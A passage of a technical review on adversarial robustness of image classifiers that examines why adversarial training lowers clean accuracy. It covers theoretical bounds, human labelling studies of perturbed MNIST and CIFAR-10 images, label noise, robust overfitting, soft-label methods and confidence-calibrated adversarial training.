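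The best possible robust accuracy is then the solution of a linear program, an optimization problem in which the goal and the limits are all weighted sums:

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_v \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; \sum_{v \in e} q_v \le 1 \;\text{ for every hyperedge } e.$$

For the two-point example, this means maximizing $0.7q_1 + 0.3q_2$ with $q_1 + q_2 \le 1$. The solution is $q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 0$, which gives 70% robust accuracy.

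The program also accounts for the limits on three examples u, v and w from three different classes. If their balls overlap only in pairs, adding the three pairwise limits gives $2(q_u + q_v + q_w) \le 3$, which leads to the limit of one half for equally frequent classes. For any frequencies, the best accuracy is $\max(p_u, p_v, p_w, \tfrac12)$ if no input lies in all three balls and $\max(p_u, p_v, p_w)$ if one does. Dai and colleagues print these expressions as losses, but by their own linear program they are accuracies. The triple overlap therefore matters only when every class makes up less than half of the data.

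Which of these cases can arise depends on the norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the balls around three points at distance d from each other first meet in pairs at ε = d/2, and all three first meet at about ε = 0.58d. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the balls are axis-aligned boxes, so if each pair of balls overlaps, all three share a point.

*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* derives the same limit by analyzing the attacker. Optimal transport studies how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here, moves of up to ε carry no penalty and longer ones are forbidden. The attacker moves the examples of each class so that different classes pile up in the same places. At each place, the best classifier predicts the class with the largest pile and is right only on that pile. The attacker therefore tries to minimize the total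 size of the largest piles, and that minimum is the best possible robust accuracy. With K classes, an optimal attack needs to gather at most K points at a time. The method also applies to continuous distributions, which have no finite list of vertices.

Dai and colleagues solved their linear program for attacks bounded in the $\ell_2$ norm. The lowest possible robust error for three MNIST digits (1, 4 and 7) was as follows.

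| ε ($\ell_2$) | 1,000 training images per digit | All training images of these digits | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% | 21.81% |
| 4 | 40.83% | not computed | 39.87% |

The error is close to zero up to about ε = 2 and then rises steeply. It is higher for the whole training set than for the sample of 1,000 images per digit, because a larger set contains more close pairs. Any such estimate is therefore a lower bound that may rise with more images.

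CIFAR-10 images lie further apart than MNIST digits. The average distance from an image to its nearest neighbor in another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, compared with 4.3 to 7.1 for the MNIST digits. RobustBench's $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10 is only 0.5. For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues could compute only upper and lower bounds because the number of hyperedges grows rapidly with ε, but the bounds are nearly equal at small ε. At ε = 3, they counted 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples of CIFAR-10 training images with overlapping balls, but including them did not change the bound.

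Trained networks fall far short of these limits. Dai and colleagues used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. On a three-class problem with CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, the robust error on the training images stayed at about 60%, compared with 67% for guessing, at an ε where the best possible error is close to zero. Larger networks helped only at ε = 1. Yang and colleagues' network fitted its training images far better, but it faced a weaker attack, since changing every color value by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ distance of only about 1.7.

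Dai and colleagues in effect tested the label-conflict explanation directly when they removed the training images that even the optimal classifier could not get right with certainty (those with $q_v$ below 1) and trained again at ε = 3. If conflicts between these images and their neighbors had been raising the network's error, removing the images should have lowered it, but the error rose from 57% to 64%. The removed images still counted toward the error, which may explain part of the rise, but the result does not support the idea that overlapping balls caused the poor fit.

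At ε = 4, the closest classes on CIFAR-10 were birds and deer, which had the highest two-class error, followed by pairs involving frogs. Cats and dogs, which a person might expect to be closest, were not among the worst pairs. Pixel distance is evidently a poor guide to what a picture shows, which is the main reason to doubt that well-separated images mean well-separated classes.

### Perturbations that change what people see

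In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn MNIST test digits into different digits without exceeding the perturbation limit ε, then asked people what the resulting images showed. Their program looked for an image of another digit that, after a small rotation or shift, was as close as possible to the original, and used it to construct the perturbation. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

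Forty people then each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a perturbation as successful if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on the same new label. At ε = 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of images and the hand edits on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. The evaluators all gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits. So at limits that researchers have used for years, the ball around a handwritten 3 can contain an image that most people read as a 5.

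Adversarial training teaches a network to keep the original label on such an image. On the relabeled images with ε = 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a classifier proven to label at least 87% of test images correctly and keep that label under any change of up to 0.4. On the 50 hand-edited images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The guarantee is valid, but for many of these images it preserves the original label, which the edit has made wrong.

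Yet the same adversarially trained network got 99% of the clean digits right, as the ordinary network did. MNIST therefore has the best evidence that balls contain other classes, but it is also the data set where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy least. Wrong labels in part of a ball don't lower clean accuracy if no clean image ever falls there and the network can distinguish that region from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues explain that MNIST digits are centered and straightened, so even an infinitely large version of the data set might not contain their altered digits. When they trained networks against an attacker who could also rotate and shift the digits slightly, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as ε grew. Varying the digits' position and angle thus brought the conflict between labels into training.

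The best evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained the network that led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking in April 2026. At 8/255, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of those images, marking their confidence as low or high, and later classified the clean versions. GPT-4 also classified the attacked versions.

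Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network, such as seeing a dog in what had been a photograph of a horse. The others no longer showed any clear object. If the three people classified the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

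The study is small, and it could overestimate or underestimate the share of balls that contain a convincing picture of another class. All three participants belonged to the team. They did markedly worse on the attacked images than on the clean ones, but they also misread more than a tenth of the clean versions, so some of the 727 images were probably hard to recognize from the start. The study could also have missed some balls, because AutoAttack searches for images that the network misclassifies, not for images that look like another class to people. Some of the balls around the 7,371 images on which the attack failed may well contain a convincing picture of another class that the network still gives the original label.

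The same researchers used the way robust accuracy grows with network size and data to estimate that it would level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. This matches the human figure, but the match could easily be luck, since the estimate is a long extrapolation and the human figure comes from a panel of three people.

Label-changing perturbations seem to appear mainly when the network under attack is already robust. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) found that small perturbations designed against ordinary networks barely affect what people report seeing. Perturbations designed against networks trained with an $\ell_2$ limit of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers at a size of 30, ten times that limit. This doesn't show that the class changes inside the balls used in training, but it suggests that training could run into wrong labels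 gradually, with the attack finding meaningless noise early on and adding features of other classes only as the network becomes more robust.

Bartoldson and colleagues give one example in which their ten-step training attack altered an image of a horse so that people could take it for either a horse or a dog. The network was still trained to label it a horse. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reported that successful attacks within 8/255 on a CIFAR-100 classifier "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well. Neither paper gives a count of such cases.

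### Separated images from classes that touch

Both lines of evidence can be right, because adversarial training uses only the training images and perturbed versions of them, which keep their original labels. When the attack makes a horse look like a dog, the network is trained to label the result "horse". No training example requires the label "dog" for that input, because no dog in the CIFAR-10 training set is close to it in pixel values. Learning the "horse" label conflicts with recognizing dogs only if the network has learned from the dog images what a dog looks like and cannot make an exception for this image. This conflict is weaker than the one in the two-point proof, and it depends on how the network generalizes.

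Collecting more images could in principle turn the weaker conflict into the literal one, but there is little sign of this on CIFAR-10. None of the 10,000 test images lies within 8/255 of a training image from another class, or even within 50/255. If the test images are independent draws from the same source as the training images, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 10,000 new images would lie that close, which is too few to explain a clean accuracy loss of about 8 points. But this estimate applies only to the original 50,000 training images. The leading models are now trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, whose distances Yang and colleagues did not measure.

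A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper objected that real-world classes are never well separated, because most real data are not selected as carefully as benchmark images. The objection is fair for applications, and Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. But the accuracy loss to be explained also occurs on those benchmarks.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to estimate the overlap of the classes themselves. They spread each class's distribution evenly over the perturbation balls, which makes the classes overlap more, and calculated how often even an optimal classifier would then be wrong. For CIFAR-10, they concluded that no classifier can have a provable robust accuracy above 67.49%. That means an error of at least 32.51%, far above the near-zero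 error that the conflict hypergraph gives at small ε. The difference comes largely from assumptions about the regions between the observed images, which can't be tested with those images alone.

At the usual $\ell_\infty$ limits, nobody has shown that a correctly labeled training image from MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN or Restricted ImageNet lies inside the ball of one from another class. Judging by the closest pairs, this first happens at an ε of 0.737 on MNIST, about 54/255 on CIFAR-10 and about 24/255 on SVHN. In the $\ell_2$ norm, some MNIST balls of radius 2 overlap, so their centers are at most 4 apart, and one image lies inside another's ball from ε = 4 at the latest. The overlapping triples on CIFAR-10 give an upper bound of 6, twelve times what RobustBench allows. The evidence that a ball can contain a picture of another class, not necessarily a training image, is solid for MNIST at 0.3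 and above. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it rests on about 280 images and the judgment of three people.

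## Labels that no longer fit the perturbed image

A perturbation can make a picture of a cat more ambiguous without making it look convincingly like a dog, but adversarial training still keeps the original one-hot label. This weaker label conflict can occur even when the perturbation ball contains no image from another class, so it could affect many more images than the overlap in the two-point proof.

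Researchers have used the idea mainly to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test set falls late in adversarial training while robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising. This problem is different from the loss of clean accuracy, and a remedy for one can leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

### How a shift in probabilities becomes label noise

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, treat the true label of an image as a probability distribution. Suppose that 90% of the images like a certain one show cats and 10% show dogs, and that a perturbation changes these probabilities to 60% and 40%. The total variation distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

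$$\tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.6| + |0.1-0.4|\big) = 0.3$$

The copied labels are still 90% cat and 10% dog, but the perturbed images are 60% cat and 40% dog, so at least 30% of the labels must be wrong. The share is exactly 30% if every error is an image that changed from cat to dog but kept the label "cat". If the old and new labels were independent, the share would be 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 42%.

However, "cat" is still the most probable class after the perturbation, and it is also the most common copied label. A network trained on the copied labels learns to be 90% confident when it should be 60% confident, but it still learns the right class. A shift of this size can therefore lower accuracy only indirectly, through what the network learns while fitting the labels. In the two-point proof, by contrast, the wrong label outnumbers the right one at the rarer point.

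Dong, Liu and Shang also prove a lower bound on the noise for a one-step attack. Apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data set grows, the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\epsilon}{2}(1-q)\frac{\sigma_m}{L} - \frac{\epsilon^2}{4}\sigma_M.$$

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned label on clean images, and L limits how fast that probability can change with the input. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of the probability inside the ball. The first step of the proof is that the attack lowers the probability of the labeled class by roughly ε times that probability's slope. The second step is that the slope can't be too small if the probability is below 1 at the image and reaches 1 somewhere else.

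For small ε, the bound grows with ε and with the ambiguity of the clean images. If every clean label is certain, as in the two-point example, then q = 1 and the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any noise. The curvature assumption is also questionable because it requires the probability to curve upward throughout the ball, but the proof uses a path to a peak, where the probability can't curve upward. If the peak is outside the ball, the assumption doesn't cover the whole path.

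A second theorem uses the probabilities of a trained network in place of the true ones. It relies on grouping nearby training images and is informative only if the groups are large. But almost no two CIFAR-10 images are within 16/255 of each other, so most groups of radius 8/255 would contain only one image. The error term would then exceed 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Larger groups reduce that term but increase another. The theorems give a reason to expect label noise but don't measure how much there is.

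### Overfitting on a fixed set of perturbed images

Dong, Liu and Shang tested the idea by separating the perturbed images from the rest of adversarial training. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, perturbed each one once using a network that was already robust, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set using ordinary training. With perturbations of up to 16/255, test error fell and later rose. It did not rise when they used the unperturbed images, or when they added Gaussian noise at a radius of 80/255.

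Overfitting therefore doesn't require an attack that keeps adapting to the network. The result fits the label-noise explanation, but adversarial perturbations also differ from random noise because they contain patterns associated with particular classes, which a network could learn. Dong, Liu and Shang did not ask people to label the perturbed images, so the experiment doesn't show how many labels no longer fit.

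They found more indirect support by training for over 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The robust test error of a fairly large network fell, rose, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Ordinary training often needs many wrong labels to produce it.

### Robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy rises

Rice, Wong and Kolter's *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reports robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. None of the standard remedies they tried worked much better on its own than early stopping, which means using the version of the network saved when its robust accuracy was highest.

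When robust accuracy falls late in training, clean accuracy usually rises. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Between its most robust checkpoint and the end of training, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% to 41.84%, while its clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82%. On SVHN, robust accuracy fell by more than 8 points and clean accuracy rose by 1.55 points. Robust overfitting therefore can't be the main cause of the clean accuracy loss. Stopping early to avoid it gives up some clean accuracy.

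Robust accuracy on test images also uses labels copied from the original images, so a mismatch between a label and the perturbed image doesn't lower the score by itself. The damage must come from how the network fits mismatched labels in training.

Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that the network memorizes labels that no longer fit the perturbed image. To test whether a network can do this, they gave CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which leave no general pattern to learn. TRADES still reached nearly 100% clean and robust accuracy on the training images. Adversarial training failed to learn the random labels at first, but succeeded when they gradually shifted from the clean loss to the adversarial loss. They attribute the initial failure to unstable gradients, because a small change in the network's weights can change which perturbation is worst.

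A network can fit the training set almost perfectly and still be robust on new images. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) construct infinitely many networks that have almost no adversarial training error and still generalize well, provided that the classes are well separated and that data quality and ε meet suitable conditions. This existence result doesn't show that training finds such networks.

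### Images that a network can only memorize

Dong, Xu and colleagues suggest that the memorized images are mostly those near a boundary between classes, whose perturbed versions deserve low confidence. They trained two networks from different random starting points and ranked the training images by adversarial loss. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, so the networks agreed on which image was harder in roughly 92% of image pairs. Difficulty therefore depends mostly on the image, but an unusual camera angle could make an image hard without making its label doubtful.

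Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often networks misclassified them during training. An adversarially trained network could reach 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set, but it scored 0% on them when they were left out. A network still classified many of the easiest images correctly under attack without having trained on them.

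They also trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. With the easy images, clean test accuracy was 78.46% after ordinary training and 61.63% after adversarial training. With the hard images, it fell from 77.60% to 19.92%, and the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 8.68%, worse than guessing. The hard images evidently contain patterns that help classify clean images but that adversarial training can barely use. These results are stronger evidence about the loss of clean accuracy than the overfitting curves, although the networks were trained on only a fifth of the usual data.

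Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images left clean accuracy almost unchanged and lowered robust accuracy by 2 percentage points.

It is less clear that the labels of the hard images cause the overfitting. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers shuffled the labels of training images that the network could not learn robustly in a way that generalized. The network fitted nearly all the random labels, yet its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct ones. If slightly unsuitable labels caused the overfitting, random ones should have made it much worse. For these images, the overfitting seems to come from memorizing them, whatever their labels.

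Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they randomized the labels of the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, but clean accuracy fell. So correct labels on hard images help a network classify clean images, even if they do little for its robustness.

Lee and colleagues try to explain this with a two-class model. Its m normal examples have a robust pattern, which survives attack, while its n hard examples have only fragile patterns and a "memorization feature", which is reliable in training but fragile in new data. In their formulas, the weight on the robust pattern is proportional to m/(m + n). They prove that training on more hard examples lowers both clean and robust accuracy on normal test examples. On hard test examples, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy.

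These effects depend on a constant term b in the classifier's score. The two classes are mirror images, so the natural choice is b = 0. With b = 0, the prediction depends only on the sign of a single weighted feature, so changing the size of its weight has no effect. The theorem's rises and falls then disappear, so the experiments are the better evidence.

### Softer labels for perturbed images

If one-hot labels encourage memorization, soft labels should reduce it. Dong, Liu and Shang first train one network adversarially and then use its adjusted predictions on perturbed images as labels for a second. To make these labels, they divide the first network's scores by a temperature T before the softmax, which makes the probabilities more even if T is above 1. They then mix these probabilities with the original one-hot label, using weights of λ for the probabilities and 1 − λ for the one-hot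 label.

On CIFAR-10, the procedure chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. If the first network assigns a perturbed cat image probabilities of 60% for cat and 40% for another class, the temperature changes them to about 57% and 43%, and mixing in the one-hot label gives 65% and 35%. If the network's original probabilities are correct, the total variation distance between the new label and the true probabilities is about 0.05, compared with 0.4 for the one-hot label.

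They choose T and λ by minimizing the cross-entropy on perturbed validation images. Those images have only their original labels, so the procedure estimates how often the original label is the right answer under attack. That may differ from what people would see in the perturbed image.

Dong, Xu and colleagues use temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's earlier predictions for each training image. The method penalizes the squared distance between that average and the network's prediction on the perturbed image. Both studies used ResNet-18 networks, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 and AutoAttack.

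| Study and labels | Clean, most robust checkpoint | Clean, last checkpoint | Robust, most robust checkpoint | Robust, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liu and Shang: one-hot | 82.67% | 84.91% | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Same study: T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 82.89% | 85.49% | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Same study: tuned T and λ | 84.26% | 84.47% | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| Dong, Xu and colleagues: one-hot | 83.75% | 84.82% | 47.74% | 41.84% |
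| Same study: uniform label smoothing | 82.68% | 85.16% | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Same study: temporal ensembling | 82.35% | 82.79% | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Tuned soft labels almost eliminate robust overfitting, reducing the fall in robust accuracy from 5.93 points to 0.25. Compared with one-hot labels, they raise clean accuracy by 1.59 points at the most robust checkpoint but lower it by 0.44 points at the last checkpoint. Most of the apparent gain comes from avoiding the clean accuracy lost to early stopping. Temporal ensembling shows more clearly that robustness and clean accuracy can change in opposite directions, since it improves robustness and lowers clean accuracy at both checkpoints.

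Lee and colleagues soften labels more for harder images. The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, and the probability assigned to the labeled class falls in proportion to the image's difficulty. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 54.03%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 87.19% to 87.13%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the method raised robust accuracy by about 2 points and clean accuracy by 0.07 points.

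On SVHN, difficulty-based smoothing raised robust accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%. Under a stronger attack, accuracy rose only from 35.20% to 42.01%, so most of the apparent improvement came from making PGD less effective.

### Features that several classes share

Soft labels could also help by preserving useful information about other classes. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) defines a cross-class feature as a feature that multiple classes share. For example, wheels appear on automobiles and trucks in CIFAR-10. They help a network rule out the eight other classes, but they also raise an automobile's "truck" score.

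A one-hot label penalizes any probability assigned to "truck". Wei and colleagues argue that a network first learns features shared between classes because they reduce a large loss, then discards them in favor of class-specific features to reduce the loss further. A soft label that gives "truck" some probability weakens the incentive to discard shared features such as wheels.

To measure how much classes share features, they used the network's last layer, which computes each class's score as a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. They recorded these products for attacked test images and averaged them within each class. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of classes, which is 1 if their features contribute in the same proportions and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. They then summed the positive similarities, which gives at most 90 for ten classes.

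At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this sum was 16.7 after ten epochs, 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the end of training. Robust accuracy also rose and then fell, from 36.9% to 47.8% and then 42.5%. The sum changed little between the most robust and last checkpoints when the network trained on soft labels from another network, or when ε was 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild.

The correlation is consistent, but memorization could cause both the loss of shared features and the fall in robust accuracy. The measure also does little to explain the loss of clean accuracy, because ordinarily trained networks scored well below adversarially trained ones despite being more accurate on clean images. However, Wei and colleagues used clean images for that measurement.

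They support the argument with a three-class model. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The network gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones. A feature that classes 1 and 2 share can separate class 1 only from class 3, so the margin over the stronger rival depends on the smaller of the two shared features. Under the worst attack, that margin is

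$$w_1x_E + w_2\min(x_C,x_C') - 2\epsilon(w_1+w_2),$$

where $x_E$ is the class's own feature and $x_C$ and $x_C'$ are its shared features. The smaller of two such features has an average of $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$. Training therefore uses shared features only when

$$\epsilon < \tfrac12\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right),$$

while it uses class-specific features up to μ/2. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limits are about 0.36 and 0.5. Wei and colleagues prove that label smoothing raises the first limit, because it rewards some score for the other classes, which shared features supply.

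They also state that shared features always help robust classification in this model, but their theorem compares the correct class with only one wrong class at a time. At ε = 0.45, giving shared features the same weight as class-specific ones raises the chance that the correct class outscores a particular wrong class from 58% to 61%. The chance that it outscores both wrong classes, which a correct prediction requires, falls from 58% to 45%. Above the limit of 0.36, adding even a little weight on shared features lowers robust accuracy. Training in this model therefore drops shared features when they stop being useful, which doesn't explain why dropping them would cause robust overfitting.

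### Labels from an ordinarily trained network

Some methods take their soft labels from an ordinarily trained network. Chen and Lee (2021), in *LTD*, argue that one-hot labels are already inaccurate for ambiguous clean images, such as photographs with several objects. They use the ordinary network's softened predictions as labels for clean images and keep the TRADES penalty on predictions that change under attack.

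With T = 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 86.20% and robust accuracy was 55.09%, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for standard TRADES. Softening further, to T = 15, raised clean accuracy to 94.72%, about the same as an ordinary network's, but reduced robust accuracy to zero. Robust accuracy during training still looked almost perfect because the attack used in training had stopped finding effective perturbations.

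Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, offer an explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. In their example, each class has two recognizable patterns. Of the images in a class, 60% contain both patterns, 20% contain only the first, and 20% contain only the second. A network that has learned only the first pattern misses the last group. Learning the second pattern always helps in ordinary training, but it may not help in adversarial training if that pattern is especially easy to attack.

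With the paper's values, learning the second pattern raises the probability of the correct class under attack from 0 to 20% on images that contain only that pattern, but lowers it from 52% to 21% on images with both patterns. (These figures correct a small arithmetic error in the paper that doesn't affect its conclusion.) There are three times as many images with both patterns, so adversarial training doesn't favor learning the second pattern. This result assumes that the second pattern is much more vulnerable than the first. If the two were equally robust, learning the second pattern would help both groups, and the probability on images with both patterns would rise slightly, to 55%.

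An ordinary network is more likely to have learned both patterns, so Zhou and Pei use its predictions on clean images as labels for the perturbed versions. They also start the new network from the ordinary network's weights and soften the labels with a temperature, because small networks often learn poorly from an ordinary network's predictions. They tested five earlier methods with such labels. On a ResNet-18, all five lowered robust accuracy and four lowered clean accuracy. On a larger network, all five raised robust accuracy and four raised clean accuracy.

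On CIFAR-10, Zhou and Pei's method raised clean accuracy from 83.92% to 86.54% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.77% to 50.01%. The baseline's robust accuracy is below the 47% to 48% that similar networks reached at their best checkpoints in the other studies, so part of the robustness gain may come from a reduction in robust overfitting. Adding a strong penalty for giving different predictions on clean and perturbed images raised robust accuracy to 51.87% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.45%, slightly below the baseline.

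The gain in clean accuracy is hard to attribute to more accurate labels for the perturbed images, because the ordinary network makes its predictions from the unaltered image. If a perturbation changes the class probabilities from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the soft label still reflects the original 90% and 10%.

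## Letting the network give another answer

With softened labels, the network still learns that a perturbed image of a cat most probably shows a cat. Two other designs do not require this. In the first, the network learns to be unsure about perturbed images, and the user discards its unsure answers. In the second, the network learns to sort perturbed images into extra classes. Both designs give much higher clean accuracy than adversarial training, and their inventors reported equal or better robustness. Later tests with stronger attacks found both designs less robust than first reported.

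### Labels that fade with distance

Stutz and colleagues wrote their two-point proof to support confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT. CCAT keeps the half-and-half batches of mixed training but changes both the attack and the label.

The usual attack lowers the network's confidence in the correct class. CCAT's attack looks for the point in the ball where the network is most confident in a wrong class:

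$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{k \ne y} \; p_k(x+\delta)$$

This suits a network whose unsure answers will be thrown away, because an attacker then needs an answer that is both wrong and confident.

The target for the altered image is a mixture of the one-hot label and the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K:

$$\tilde{y} = \lambda(\delta)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

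An unchanged image has λ = 1 and keeps its one-hot label. At the edge of the ball, λ = 0 and the target is uniform. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the label approaches uniform, and Stutz and colleagues chose ρ = 10, which makes the change very fast. With ten classes and ε = 0.03, a perturbation of 1/255 lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to about 32%. Halfway to the edge, that target is within 0.1 percentage points of 10%. Most labels in the adversarial half of the batch are therefore nearly uniform, so they rarely conflict with other labels.

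At test time, the network rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 held-out clean images so that the network accepts at least 99% of those it classifies correctly. On SVHN, the threshold was about 60%. They hoped that a network trained to have low confidence at the edge of the ball would also have low confidence beyond it, and so would reject kinds of attack not seen in training.

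*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) points to a weakness in this plan. Training calibrates the network's confidence in the true class, but the test-time rule uses its confidence in the class it predicts. When the network misclassifies an input, these are different classes, and its confidence in the predicted one may not be calibrated.

### The third claim about the two points

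In the two-point example, input 0 belongs to class 2 and occurs with probability $p_0$, and input ε belongs to class 1. Adversarial and mixed training both misclassify the rarer point. The proposition's third claim is that CCAT has zero clean error if

$$\lambda(\epsilon) < \min\left\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}, \frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right\}.$$

To see where this comes from, take a classifier that is right at both points. The attack moves each example to the other point, where the network is most confident in the wrong class. With two classes, a moved example puts a weight of (1 + λ)/2 on its own label and (1 − λ)/2 on the other, where λ is short for λ(ε). Adding the clean and moved examples at each point gives the confidences with the lowest loss:

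$$p(\text{class 2 at } 0) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\frac{1-\lambda}{2}, \qquad p(\text{class 1 at } \epsilon) = (1-p_0) + p_0\frac{1-\lambda}{2}$$

Both are above one half exactly when the condition holds. With $p_0 = 0.7$ and λ(ε) = 0, the confidence in the correct class is 0.85 at 0 and 0.65 at ε. The clean error is therefore zero, compared with 30% for mixed training.

In this example, fading the label solves the problem in the same way as giving the adversarial loss a smaller weight α in mixed training. The uniform part of the target gives both classes equal probability, so a moved example pulls the prediction toward its own label only λ times as strongly as a clean one does. The right-hand side of the condition is therefore the same as the limit on α/(1 − α) in mixed training.

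The proof also misses a condition. With λ(ε) = 0, the claim fails once the more common class makes up more than about 80% of the examples. If the classifier's confidence in each wrong class is no higher at the other point, the attack gains nothing by moving, so every example stays where it is and keeps its one-hot label. The uniform targets then vanish from the loss, which drops suddenly, but the proof treats the loss as continuous there. At $p_0 = 0.7$ the claim still holds, because the accurate classifier has a total loss of 1.07 and the best one that gives the same answer everywhere has 1.22. At $p_0 = 0.9$ the losses are 0.89 and 0.65, so training favors the classifier that always answers class 2, which has a clean error of 10%.

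Stutz and colleagues conclude that CCAT can "improve accuracy while preserving robustness", but the example proves only the improvement in accuracy. Suppose an attacker moves an input from 0 to ε. The network answers class 1 with 65% confidence, as it does for every clean example at ε. A threshold that keeps 99% of the clean examples must accept that answer, because 30% of them are at ε. The attacker can also succeed by moving an input from ε to 0, so the robust error is 100% even with rejection.

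Raising the threshold to 70% makes the network reject everything at ε. It then fails on the clean examples there, and an attacker can still move them to 0, where the network accepts them as class 2. The network therefore fails on 30% of the examples, as does a network that always answers class 2. No rejection rule can do better, because the network receives the same input for a clean example at ε and an example moved there.

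### The results from 2020

On CIFAR-10, Stutz and colleagues trained the same small network in four ways and let all four versions reject low-confidence answers. They ran seven attacks, with up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the most damaging result for each of 1,000 test images. The last five columns give the error under attack after rejection. The networks had trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.03. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm counts how many values change.

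| Training | Clean error | Clean error after rejection | $\ell_\infty$ 0.03 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.06 | $\ell_2$ 2 | $\ell_1$ 24 | $\ell_0$ 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Mixed | 16.6% | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| Adversarial | 19.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 72.3% |
| CCAT | 10.1% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% | 23.0% |

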